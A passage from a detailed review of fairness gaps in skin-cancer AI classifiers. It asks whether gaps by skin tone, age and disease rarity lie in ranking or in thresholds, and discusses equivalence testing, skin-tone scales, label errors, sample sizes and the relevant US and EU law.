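| Refitting the last layer with mostly unfamiliar Stanford cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |
| The same, with recalibration | 85.9% | 84.2% |

Recalibration alone produced about a third of the total improvement on clinicians' photographs and more than half on patients' photographs. Full retraining on the old images added only about one point more. Adding new cases brought a large further gain, but only when the team favoured diseases that were scarce in the original training set. Randomly chosen cases did no better than recalibration.

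Refitting the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network and took a fraction of the computation. Kumar and colleagues got a different result on Fitzpatrick17k, possibly because they used a different encoder. Google's encoder was trained on a very large collection of captioned web images and then on tens of thousands of skin cases, so it probably already produced features that could distinguish the unfamiliar diseases. Kumar and colleagues started with a standard network trained to recognise everyday objects, then trained it on part of one dermatology collection.

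Recalibration succeeded here with a model that scores each patient for many conditions. Recalibrating Google's model can raise infections relative to moles, for instance, which changes the diagnoses that reach the top three. The same success can't be expected from a program that gives each lesion a single cancer score, because ordinary recalibration leaves the ranking of lesions unchanged. For a ranking gap, the relevant comparison in the table is between retraining with the old images and retraining with new ones, where the new images accounted for most of the improvement.

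The team also didn't aim its remedies at any group of patients. Adding the Stanford cases left the differences between demographic groups unchanged, which is unsurprising because the team chose those cases by disease. The study had too few patients of skin types V–VI to show what would happen if developers also chose new cases by skin tone.

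## Is the gap in the ranking or at the threshold?

The best way to fix a performance gap in a skin-cancer program depends on whether the program ranks one group's lesions less accurately or only has its threshold in the wrong place for them. Lotfinia and colleagues ran the largest test of which problem is more common, but most of their evidence comes from chest X-rays, and their results on skin are harder to interpret.

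### 133 classifiers, one threshold each

The study used 702,206 images from ten public collections. Of the 133 classifiers, 117 detect one of 13 findings in chest X-rays, such as pneumonia or fluid around the lung. Eight detect malignancy in skin images, and eight detect glaucoma in retinal images.

To find out how large a gap chance alone can produce, the team drew 1,000 random samples from the test patients, keeping each patient's images together. In each sample, they measured the change in every group's result from its value on the full test set, then subtracted the smallest change from the largest. An observed gap counted as significant if it was larger than nearly all of these chance gaps, after a correction for the number of classifiers.

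Sampling patients instead of images made a large difference, because X-rays of the same person tend to get similar scores. When the team shuffled the race labels among patients, so that no true gap could exist, a test that treated every image as independent still found a "significant" gap in false positive rates 52% of the time. The test that sampled patients found one 5% of the time, as it should.

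None of the 117 X-ray classifiers showed a significant race gap in AUROC at either of the two American hospitals that recorded race. But the false positive rate differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 points, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6 points. At the first hospital, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance.

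The pattern is clearest in patients under 40 at that hospital. Among X-rays without the finding, the classifiers flagged a median of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. They detected the finding in 50% of cases for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, both groups have an AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79. The Hispanic patients' scores were simply lower, as in group B of the invented example.

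Pooling the hospitals would have hidden this. When all the X-ray collections were combined, 40 of the 117 classifiers showed a significant race gap in AUROC, because the hospitals treat different proportions of each race group, so a difference between hospitals can look like a difference between races.

Changing the encoder made little difference. The team trained 22 more encoders, some on race-balanced data. The median race gap in false positives was 9.6 points with balanced data, 9.2 points with the public encoders and 9.3 points with an encoder whose weights were random. This suggests that balancing the encoder's training data would not by itself remove a threshold gap. However, the team did not fine-tune any encoder for diagnosis or test any method of changing the threshold. The race gap in sensitivity was not significant at either hospital, so the firm result concerns false positives,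 not missed disease.

### The results on skin

The skin classifiers learned from three collections, ISIC 2019, Fitzpatrick17k and DDI. The table shows how many of the eight had a significant gap.

| Groups compared | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type (I–II, III–IV, V–VI) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Sex | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Age (four bands) | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

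For age and sex, the results resemble those for race in X-rays. The median gap in false positive rates between the highest and lowest age bands was 31.9 points. For skin type, the classifiers showed no significant gap in ranking or at the threshold, so this study is not evidence that the skin-tone gap is at the threshold.

The skin-type comparison used 5,000 test images, 4,804 from Fitzpatrick17k and 196 from DDI. Of these, 689 showed skin of types V and VI, and perhaps 75 of those were malignant. By a rough calculation, the comparison would probably have detected a gap of more than about five percentage points in false positive rates, but it could have missed a ten-point gap in sensitivity.

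The classifiers were also trained on other images from the same collections, including cancers on dark skin. ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model had not been trained on DDI images when Stanford tested them. The study's null result is therefore compatible with a large gap in a program trained almost entirely on light skin and then used on dark skin in a new clinic.

Another weakness of Fitzpatrick17k is that errors in its labels can make a real gap look smaller. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023) explain in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* that random errors in test labels make a model look worse than it is, especially where it performs best. If 15% of the images labelled malignant and 15% of those labelled benign were wrong at random, a true AUROC gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.07.

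### The DDI gaps tested against chance

Lotfinia and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in 22 published studies by other teams, nine of which gave enough figures to calculate how large a gap chance would produce. Among comparisons of models, one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. For the three models tested on DDI, none of the six AUROC gaps was significant, compared with seven of the 12 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate.

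| Model | Lesions | AUROC gap, light minus dark | Average gap from chance alone | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | All | 0.09 | 0.053 | 0.32 |
| DeepDerm | All | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.25 |
| HAM10000 | All | 0.15 | 0.052 | 0.16 |
| ModelDerm | Common | −0.02 | 0.069 | 0.92 |
| DeepDerm | Common | 0.09 | 0.073 | 0.61 |
| HAM10000 | Common | 0.13 | 0.071 | 0.31 |

All but one of the gaps are larger than chance would produce on average, but none is large enough to rule chance out. This is partly because the correction for multiple tests covered 36 comparisons, including 20 from a single study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Without the correction, the p-value for the HAM10000 model's gap on all lesions would be about 0.02. Correcting for just the three DDI models would make it about 0.07, so the reanalysis is right that this gap, taken alone, is not firmly established.

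The error rates give clearer evidence. On all lesions, the gaps in false positive rate for ModelDerm and DeepDerm were significant, so their lower scores for benign lesions on dark skin are unlikely to be due to chance. At least part of their gap is therefore at the threshold.

The three dermatologists who judged the same photographs showed a similar pattern. All four gaps in their error rates were significant, but neither of their AUROC gaps was.

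### An audit of ISIC 2020

In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) present free software for testing a model's performance in many subgroups at once, including combinations such as young women. As a demonstration, they fine-tuned a standard network on 80% of the ISIC 2020 training images and tested it on the rest. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but AUROC did not, and the model was very poorly calibrated overall.

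This looks like another threshold gap, but accuracy is the wrong measure for finding one because it depends on how common cancer is. In the 2020 challenge's test images, a program that called every lesion benign would miss every melanoma but still be 98.7% accurate for patients under 50 and 96.6% accurate for older ones. Sutariya and Petersen attribute most of the accuracy differences to the subgroups' different malignancy rates.

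The audit was also unlikely to find a modest ranking gap. Melanomas are so scarce in the collection that many subgroups would have had only a few, and the audit required a p-value of 0.01 or less. The software limits the number of tests by comparing each subgroup only with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it, such as women under 25 with men of 25 and over, but it still corrects for the tests it runs. The audit could not check for gaps by skin tone, because ISIC 2020 did not record it.

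Their second demonstration, on chest X-rays, is closer to a true threshold gap. A network that classified X-rays as free of disease or not had significantly different specificity across race groups but no significant difference in AUROC. The ROC curves for Black and White patients nearly coincided, but the shared threshold fell at different points on them.

### Does "no significant difference" mean equal?

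People who favor adjusting the threshold reason that if tests find no difference in AUROC, the model ranks lesions equally well in each group. The groups would then share a ROC curve, and separate thresholds could give them the same sensitivity and false positive rate without retraining. Each step can fail. For skin tone, the weakest is inferring that the AUROCs are equal because tests found no difference, and Lotfinia and colleagues themselves warn against this inference.

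For skin type, an observed AUROC gap usually had to exceed about 0.074 to be significant in their test, and the correction for multiple tests raises that minimum further. Even without the correction, a true gap of 0.074 would reach significance only about half the time, because chance makes the observed gap smaller than the true one as often as larger.

The team checked the test's power on X-rays by adding random noise to one race group's scores until the ranking within that group was worse. The test detected the gap 25% of the time when the median AUROC gap was 0.042, and 64% of the time when it was 0.078. The team also simulated the test they had applied to published studies. When one group's AUROC was 0.10 lower, that test detected the difference in 71% of simulated studies in a typical setting, or 37% with a more cautious formula.

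Gaps below 0.074 are plausible for skin tone. The gap for malignant lesions was 0.068 when Kumar's team trained a model in the ordinary way on Fitzpatrick17k, and 0.07 in Tjiu and Lu's rough pooled estimate. The test on skin type would probably have missed a gap of either size.

A gap of this size matters to patients. Suppose the program's AUROC is 0.85 for one group and 0.92 for group A, and that group's benign lesions score the same as group A's. At the shared threshold, the program would catch 62% of that group's cancers, compared with 80% of group A's. Lowering the threshold to catch 80% would mean flagging 27% of that group's benign lesions instead of 12%.

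In this example, a 0.07 difference in AUROC produces an 18-point difference in sensitivity. A study can therefore find a significant gap in sensitivity but not in AUROC, even when worse ranking causes the whole sensitivity gap. Comparing counts of significant gaps, such as "none of six" against "seven of 12", exaggerates how much of the problem is at the threshold.

The DDI results also look stronger together than separately, since all three models ranked lesions worse on dark skin. But the models scored the same photographs, so an unusually hard set of dark-skin cancers would worsen all three results. The models' average gap on all lesions is 0.117. A gap that large would have a p-value of about 0.002 if chance had affected each model independently, and about 0.08 if it had affected all three identically. The actual p-value is somewhere between, so a ranking gap on DDI is likely but not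 certain.

When the comparison is limited to common diseases, the average gap falls to 0.07 and the p-value is between about 0.2 and 0.45. This comparison best separates skin tone from the mix of diseases, but with only 16 cancers on dark skin, its gap is also the one most easily explained by chance.

### Does equal AUROC mean the same curve?

Even if the AUROCs were proven equal, new thresholds might not be able to equalise the error rates. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) shows that equal AUROCs guarantee only that the two groups' ROC curves cross somewhere. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants from two groups with equal AUROC. At a strict cut-off, it rejects 30% of the reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in the other. The rejection rates for reliable borrowers are equal, at 20%, only at a looser cut-off that also accepts about a quarter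 of the applicants who will not repay.

The same could happen with skin cancer if one group's cancers are more varied. Suppose group D's benign lesions score like group A's, but its malignant scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2, because some of its cancers are obvious and others look like moles. Group D's AUROC is also 0.92.

| Sensitivity chosen for each group | False positives, group A | False positives, group D |
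|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7% |
| 95% | 36% | 55% |

The program works better for group D than for the other group at 80% sensitivity, but much worse at 95%, which is closer to what a clinic would want for melanoma. At 95%, no choice of thresholds gives both groups the same false-negative and false-positive rates.

Vogel and colleagues propose comparing groups at several points in the range of thresholds that will be used. They constrained a model that predicts reoffending to have equal AUROCs across groups, and found that it still ranked African-American defendants who did not reoffend slightly worse in the top quarter of scores. Constraints at two points within that range removed nearly all the remaining difference. Few skin studies report enough of the ROC curve to allow this comparison.

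### When a threshold has nothing to work with

A new threshold would do little for DeepDerm on dark skin, even if the ranking gap on DDI were entirely due to chance or case mix, because the program ranked those lesions no better than random. At the top of the 95% interval for its AUROC on them (0.58), it would still have to flag about 71% of benign lesions to catch 80% of the cancers, assuming that benign and malignant scores follow bell curves of equal width.

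Daneshjou and colleagues could not establish precisely how much worse DeepDerm ranks lesions on dark skin than on light skin, but they did establish that it ranks them badly on dark skin. It also ranked them poorly on light skin (0.61), so finding equal performance in the two groups would not be a reason to leave the model as it is.

Retraining may not close a ranking gap, however. Petersen and colleagues explain that a model can do worse on a group either because it falls short of what is possible for that group or because the task is harder in that group for any model. They cite a study of chest X-rays in which a model trained only on women still did worse on women than on men for some conditions, including collapsed lung, possibly because breast tissue partly hides the chest in an X-ray. Where the task is harder, more images of the same kind may not help, and developers may need better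 images or other information about the patient.

On DDI, the task itself was probably not much harder on dark skin, because fine-tuning closed the gap.

### Skin tone

The ranking gap on DDI could be due to dark skin itself, the larger share of uncommon diseases among the dark-skin cancers, or chance. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

ModelDerm is the best candidate for a threshold fix. It ranked common diseases about equally well on light and dark skin, though the interval for its AUROC on dark skin is wide (0.57 to 0.82). DeepDerm and the HAM10000 model ranked even common diseases too poorly on dark skin for any threshold to work well. Retraining is better supported for those two, because fine-tuning closed their gaps.

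### Age

The evidence for a threshold gap is strongest for age. In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, all eight skin classifiers had significant age differences in both error rates, but none had a significant age difference in AUROC. In PROVE-AI, ADAE also raised far more false alarms in older patients, although its AUROC differed little by age.

A well-calibrated program should produce some of this difference. The ISIC 2019 labels count both skin cancers and actinic keratosis, a sun-related precancer, as malignant, and all of these become more common with age. An older patient's lesion should therefore get a higher score on average, and more of the benign ones will cross a fixed threshold. Whether to raise the threshold for older patients is a judgement about how many biopsies they should accept, since raising it would also lower sensitivity.

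Ranking may also worsen at the oldest ages, as ADAE's did in the German hospitals. Performance declined with age in all three networks that Raumanns and colleagues tried: an ordinary one, one that also learned to predict the patient's age, and one trained to hide it. Petersen and colleagues point out that older patients tend to have more other illnesses, which may make diagnosis harder. In chest X-rays, where the age groups were larger, the age gap in AUROC was significant within hospitals in 64 of 117 classifiers. In skin programs, a separate threshold probably removes most of the age gap but leaves a smaller one among the oldest patients.

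### Rarity

For uncommon diseases, the gap is in the ranking. If the few uncommon benign lesions score like the rest, the AUROC for all cancers is the average of the AUROCs for common and uncommon cancers, weighted by the number of each. On that assumption, the DDI figures imply AUROCs for the 48 uncommon cancers of about 0.42 for ModelDerm, 0.36 for DeepDerm and 0.57 for the HAM10000 model. The first two are below 0.5, which means that ModelDerm and DeepDerm tended to score uncommon cancers below benign lesions.

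The same calculation gives about 0.46 for the dermatologists who saw only the photographs, which might mean that the photographs don't contain enough information. But fine-tuning on dark skin worked, and most of the cancers there were uncommon, which suggests that they do, unless the models had learned something peculiar to Stanford's photographs. Either way, the clinic can't set a separate threshold for this group, because it can't identify the group before diagnosis.

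Poor ranking can also go unnoticed within the groups that hospitals record. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search, which did not rely on recorded attributes, for chest X-rays on which a model for detecting an enlarged heart did badly. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 across the recorded groups and from 0.67 to 0.89 across the groups that the search found. The only significant AUROC gap in all the experiments, 0.188, was in a group that the search found. An audit by skin type alone could likewise miss poor ranking in a cluster of, say, nail melanomas.

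### An equivalence test

An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out equal AUROCs. To show that adjusting the threshold is enough, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend this test, with the margin fixed in advance.

Suppose the researchers choose a margin of 0.05 and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC between light and dark skin. If the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the groups rank about equally well. If the whole interval lies above 0.05, there is a ranking gap. Otherwise the study is too small to decide.

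On all DDI lesions, the intervals are roughly −0.02 to 0.20 for ModelDerm, 0.00 to 0.22 for DeepDerm and 0.04 to 0.26 for the HAM10000 model. All three suggest a ranking gap, but none is conclusive.

The margin needs a clinical justification. In the invented example, an AUROC 0.05 below group A's would still lower sensitivity at the shared threshold from 80% to about 67%. A stricter margin would be safer but require many more patients. Researchers should also compare the groups' false positive rates at the high sensitivities that clinics use, such as 90% and 95%, because these rates can differ even when the AUROCs are equal.

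The patients should come from one hospital, or the researchers should analyse each hospital separately, because pooling hospitals produced apparent race gaps in the X-ray study. As in any study of skin tone itself, the cancers and the benign lesions should be matched between the groups. The labels should come from biopsies, and the program should not have trained on any of the images.

If the model's true AUROC is 0.85 in both groups and there are four benign lesions for every cancer, a test needs about 430 cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming that the model ranks lesions equally well in both, to within 0.05 AUROC. DDI has only 48 cancers on dark skin.

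## Can the group be identified, and are there enough cases?

A clinic can correct a threshold gap only for patients whose group it knows. Using separate thresholds or models for each group, or sending dark-skinned patients to a doctor, requires knowing the skin tone of every new patient. Reweighting and GroupDRO require it only for the training images. With any of these methods, the clinic also needs enough cancer cases from the group to check that the method worked.

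### What the scales measure

Fitzpatrick devised his skin types to help doctors choose ultraviolet doses for treating psoriasis, so the types describe how skin burns and tans. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* notes that the original scale had no categories for darker skin, and that a person's type stays the same when their skin colour changes with sun exposure.

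The Monk scale has ten shades, and a rater picks the one closest to the patient's skin. It describes appearance directly, but there is little public documentation of how the sociologist Ellis Monk chose or spaced the shades.

The individual typology angle (ITA) replaces the rater with a calculation. It uses lightness, L\*, which runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b\*, which runs from blue to yellow:

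ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Lighter skin has a larger angle. If L\* is 65 and b\* is 15, the angle is 45°, which researchers usually class as light skin. If an underexposed photograph lowers L\* to 55, the angle falls to 18°, in the range usually called tan.

In *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, with 10 to 12 patients of each Fitzpatrick type. A dermatologist assigned the type from the patient's answer to a question about burning and tanning. Two raters then matched the skin at up to 24 places on each body to the Monk scale and to 138 Pantone swatches. For 47 of the patients, the team also measured colour with a colorimeter held against the skin.

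Repeated colorimeter readings agreed very closely (0.98, where 1 is perfect). The two raters agreed well on Monk shades (0.75) but much less on Pantone swatches (0.45 for depth of pigment). Of the three scales, Fitzpatrick types matched measured colour worst, although the categories overlapped heavily on all three.

Race would be a poor substitute for any of these measures. Of the ten patients with type IV skin, four were White, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian and two gave another race.

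### Reading skin tone from a photograph

Most image collections have no record of skin tone, so researchers often estimate it from the pictures. Automatic skin-type classifiers could fill in the missing labels if they were accurate enough, but comparisons with the patient in person suggest that they are much less accurate than the 95% or more sometimes claimed.

Weir and colleagues calculated the ITA from dermoscopic images and compared it with the colorimeter's readings. Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.19, depending on the lighting mode. They also asked users of a medical labelling app to judge Fitzpatrick type from the images. The majority answer matched the dermatologist's in-person assessment for 55.8% of lesions, most often for type VI (79.6%) and least often for type IV (36.1%).

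Software designed for the task does better than a simple colour calculation, but not well enough to support the claim. Khalkhali and colleagues removed the dark frame and the lesion from each ISIC image before estimating the Monk shade of the remaining skin. Their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69 with shades people had assigned. Rank correlation is a different measure from accuracy, but a value of 0.69 still means that many images are ranked in the wrong order by shade.

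A figure above 95% could be correct without showing that a program can identify dark-skinned patients in a clinic. If 95% of the patients in a test have skin types I–IV, a program that labels every patient as I–IV is 95% accurate. A program can also score highly by closely reproducing the labels that people gave to the same photographs, including their mistakes.

Human raters also have trouble judging skin tone from photographs. One of Weir's raters, working from whole-body photographs taken in white light, rated skin an average of 0.7 Monk shades lighter than in person. The photograph and in-person ratings agreed least on the soles of the feet, where many melanomas in Black patients grow.

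Clinics can avoid most of these problems by recording skin tone during the appointment. Asking the patient about sunburn is free. A colorimeter reading takes a few seconds, but the clinic has to buy the device, which has had little testing outside research. Existing image collections can't be corrected this way because the patients are no longer available to measure.

Another option is to measure the contrast between the lesion and the surrounding skin instead of skin tone. Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, tested three networks that outline lesions. The networks' accuracy had little relation to Fitzpatrick type or average ITA, but it fell when the lesion's colour was close to that of the surrounding skin. A clinic could send low-contrast images to a doctor without classifying anyone's skin. However, most of the images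 showed types I–II, so the study can't rule out an effect of dark skin, and it did not test diagnosis.

### Broad and narrow groups

The choice of groups affects both the size of the measured gap and the performance of models trained for each group. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity* tested the second effect by training networks, on 165 images each, to separate benign lesions from basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma. On types I–II, a network trained only on those types had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.84 for one trained on a mixture of types I–IV. On types III–IV, the corresponding figures were 0.89 and 0.86, though that difference could be due to chance.

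The experiment merged groups of lighter skin. It didn't test whether separating type V from type VI would help, which matters more for darker-skinned patients. DDI has only a combined label for the two types. The network trained on equal numbers from all three groups did best on types V–VI (0.93) and worst on types I–II (0.83), the reverse of the usual gap.

The choice of skin-tone scale can also affect how clearly a gap shows up. Weir and colleagues ran ADAE on 587 lesions that dermatologists had considered benign. Its scores differed more between distant Monk shades than between distant Fitzpatrick types, and were higher on average for Monk shades 8 and 9. If that pattern holds, ADAE would give dark-skinned patients more false alarms, as ChatGPT-4o did, but only 38 of the lesions were on skin of those two shades. The study also can't show how ADAE's sensitivity varies, because none of the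 lesions was a known cancer.

### Labels that depend on skin tone

Errors in the medical labels can also vary with skin tone. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, studied 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k photographs on which experts had marked visible signs such as redness and scaling. After removing duplicates, they compared light and dark skin within each disease. The odds that an expert had marked redness on dark skin were 0.17 times the odds on light skin. If experts marked redness in half the light-skin photographs of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Experts marked darkened and lightened patches more often on dark skin.

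A network trained on these labels reproduced the pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness, although it never received the patient's skin type. Three standard methods for finding labelling errors did worse than a simple guess based on the disease alone, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65 against 0.72. This is probably because they relied on a model that had learned the same omissions, so its predictions matched the faulty labels.

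Li and colleagues couldn't confirm that the experts had missed redness. Captions written by other dermatologists did not mention redness more often in the dark-skin photographs where the experts had marked none. However, that comparison used only 109 images, and the caption writers had seen the same photographs. The more frequent patches may be partly real, since inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin.

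The study covers visible signs and mostly non-cancerous diseases. For cancer, a biopsy allows a diagnosis that doesn't depend on what someone can see in a photograph, although a doctor still decides whom to biopsy. Testing a program against diagnoses made from photographs is less reliable, because both may miss the same cancers.

### A group threshold when 20% of labels are wrong

In the invented example, suppose a clinic has 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 5% of the lesions in each group are malignant. Group B's scores are lower, so it needs a threshold of 0.36 to reach 80% sensitivity.

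If the clinic mislabels 20% of patients in each group, its records will show 2,600 patients in group B, 1,800 of whom belong to group A. When the clinic tunes group B's threshold on these records, group A's higher-scoring cancers will push it up to 0.86. The 200 group B patients recorded as group A will get a threshold close to the original.

| Labelling errors | Threshold for patients labelled B | True sensitivity in group B |
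|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 80% |
| 20% of group B, 2% of group A | 0.46 | 72% |
| 20% of both groups | 0.86 | 61% |
| 20% of both groups, with cancer in 1% of group B's lesions | 1.08 | 54% |
| No separate threshold | 1.16 | 52% |

Labelling errors in the larger group do more damage than those in the smaller one. If 20% of each group is mislabelled, the separate threshold closes only a third of the gap. If cancer is also rarer in group B, it closes almost none of the gap, because 90 of the 98 cancers labelled B come from group A.

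A real clinic would probably make fewer mistakes about group A, since people rarely mistake very light skin for very dark skin. Mistakes are most likely near the boundary, and Weir's app users identified type IV least accurately. A clinic can also tune the threshold on a carefully labelled set. If the errors then occur only when staff record new patients, group B's sensitivity will be about 74%.

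### How many cancers a check needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many cancers the study includes, not how many benign lesions. If a program catches a share s of n cancers, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). With DDI's 48 cancers on skin types V–VI and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin is 11 percentage points either way.

That formula is unreliable for very small samples, where an exact calculation is better. A program that finds five of six cancers could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. In the two-hospital study by Thomas and colleagues, DERM referred both of the cancers on skin types V–VI, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 16%.

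A study needs about 246 cancers to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within five percentage points. It needs about 290 cancers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% sensitivity in one and 70% in the other.

A threshold has to be tested on different cases from the ones used to choose it. If a clinic chose a new threshold using half of DDI's 48 dark-skin cancers, the threshold's true sensitivity could easily be 16 percentage points away from the target. If the clinic then measured that sensitivity on the other 24 cancers, the measurement would also have a margin of error of 16 points.

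One clinic is unlikely to collect enough cases. If 1% of the lesions referred on dark skin are malignant, it would need 24,600 referrals to find 246 cancers. At about one new case a year per 100,000 people, the roughly 40 million Black Americans have about 400 melanomas a year, so a study of melanoma alone would need more than half of a year's cases. Including squamous cell and basal cell carcinomas would add cases, but a program could do well on those and still miss melanomas.

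### Cancers on dark skin in public collections

The best-known collections are far short of that number, or have labels too unreliable to use it.

| Collection | Cancers on types V–VI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DDI | 48 | Two-thirds are uncommon diseases |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 206 images | Many duplicates and wrong labels |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 6 | Too few for any estimate |
| ISIC test set of Koole and colleagues | 3 to 6 on type V, almost none on type VI | Too few for any estimate |
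| PROVE-AI | 0 | No patients of these types |

Koole and colleagues call a sensitivity calculated from six cancers on Fitzpatrick type IV skin statistically meaningless. They drew their test images from the larger ISIC collection, where only about 15% of images had a Fitzpatrick label.

With 206 dark-skin cancers, Fitzpatrick17k appears to come close to 246, but many of its photographs are near-duplicates. Li and colleagues used an independent audit that kept 11,394 of its 16,577 images. Among the photographs with marked signs, removing duplicates cut the dark-skin images from 424 to 242 and the light-skin ones from 1,524 to 1,176. If the dark-skin cancers shrink in the same proportion as the dark-skin images, only about 120 remain. Even pooled, the collections in the table would then supply fewer than 200 dark-skin cancers, from different cameras and with labels of very different quality.

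Excluding unclear diagnoses shrinks the collections further. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity* was left with 216 benign and malignant images of skin types V–VI from DDI and Fitzpatrick17k. Its dark-skin model used 165 for training and 50 for testing, so its 20 runs split almost the same images in different ways.

Matching cases by disease is even harder. Carrión and Norouzi grouped DDI's diagnoses into 65 categories, 25 of which had only one photograph.

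### Fixes that don't carry over

A developer might avoid the shortage by correcting a model on one large collection and supplying it to many clinics. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this approach on chest X-rays. They trained 3,456 models on images from a Boston hospital, with ordinary training and five alternatives, including GroupDRO and adversarial removal of patient characteristics. They measured gaps in missed disease by age, race, sex, and race and sex combined. On other X-rays from the same hospital, several methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC.

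The team then ran the models on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that had ranked X-rays well in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but models with small gaps in Boston did not always have small gaps in the new collections. For five of the 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was negative, meaning that the models with the smallest gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. For three more, the correlation was positive but weak.

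Using a model at a new hospital can reopen a gap between groups if its errors increase more for one group than another. A model trained on Stanford X-rays wrongly classed ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing models whose internal features carried the least information about patients' characteristics led to smaller gaps in new collections, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial removal did best of the six training methods, which is some evidence in its favour, although it widened the skin-tone gap for cancers in Kumar and colleagues' Fitzpatrick17k experiment.

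The team trained and tested its skin models on the same collection and compared performance only by age and sex, so the results don't show whether a fix for skin tone would work on another collection. Changes to training narrowed the age and sex gaps, as they did with the X-rays.

Carrión and Norouzi ran a small direct test on skin. They trained one classifier on real photographs from a checked subset of Fitzpatrick17k, and another on synthetic images made from that subset and then on the real photographs. On DDI, the second classifier scored better on equal accuracy across skin tones (0.80 against 0.74). But this was because it was less accurate on dark skin, the group the first classifier had handled best. Accuracy there was 77.5% instead of 87.5%, a difference of about four photographs out of 40, while accuracy on light skin was 64.3% for both. The second classifier also scored better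 on how evenly it detected true cases (0.70 against 0.50).

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases (2025)* gives a general reason for such failures. Every method for removing bias relies on an assumption about the bias's cause, and the same training data can fit opposite assumptions. For example, a threshold lowered to make up for one hospital's poor camera would cause extra false alarms at a hospital with a better one.

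Each hospital therefore has to repeat its checks when its equipment or patients change. Because there are so few cancers on dark skin, it will usually have to pool its results with those of other hospitals. A fall in the group's scores or in the share of its lesions flagged would show up sooner than a fall in sensitivity, because those measures don't depend on cancers alone. But neither would prove that the program is missing more cancers.

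### What the law allows

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. The current rule (Federal Register, 2024) applies the ban to tools that support decisions about patient care. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

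The rule does not prohibit such inputs. A hospital may use skin tone to set a threshold, but it would be wise to keep evidence that this reduces missed cancers without an unreasonable number of biopsies. It is less clear how the rule treats a program that takes only a photograph as input. Nobody enters the patient's colour, so a hospital might conclude that it need not look for such programs, even though the general ban still applies to how it uses their results.

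Hospitals had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that policy changes and a reorganisation had left the government's enforcement plans unclear. In October 2025, a federal court struck out the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force.

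A change to related regulations may matter more. Section 1557 takes its ban on race and colour discrimination from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced a rule ending liability under its Title VI regulations for practices that are discriminatory in effect but not in purpose. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* says the rule took effect immediately.

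The new rule left the duty concerning decision tools in place, but it could make complaints about an unintended skin-tone gap harder to pursue. A clinic that sets thresholds by skin colour deliberately treats patients differently, even if it does so to find more cancers, so it may face closer scrutiny than a clinic that leaves the gap alone. A threshold based on measured skin tone, with evidence that it improves detection, is easier to defend than one based on recorded race.

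In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to health data and to data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. A hospital can still record skin type for diagnosis and treatment, subject to safeguards such as professional secrecy. The Racial Equality Directive bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in healthcare, but lets member states adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to that origin. The directive doesn't mention skin tone, which gives a hospital another reason to measure skin tone instead of relying on a patient's ethnicity.

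The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need an outside assessment as high-risk and requires their developers to examine the data for bias. Developers may use specially protected data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the protected data and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year and allowing wider use of protected data to correct bias.

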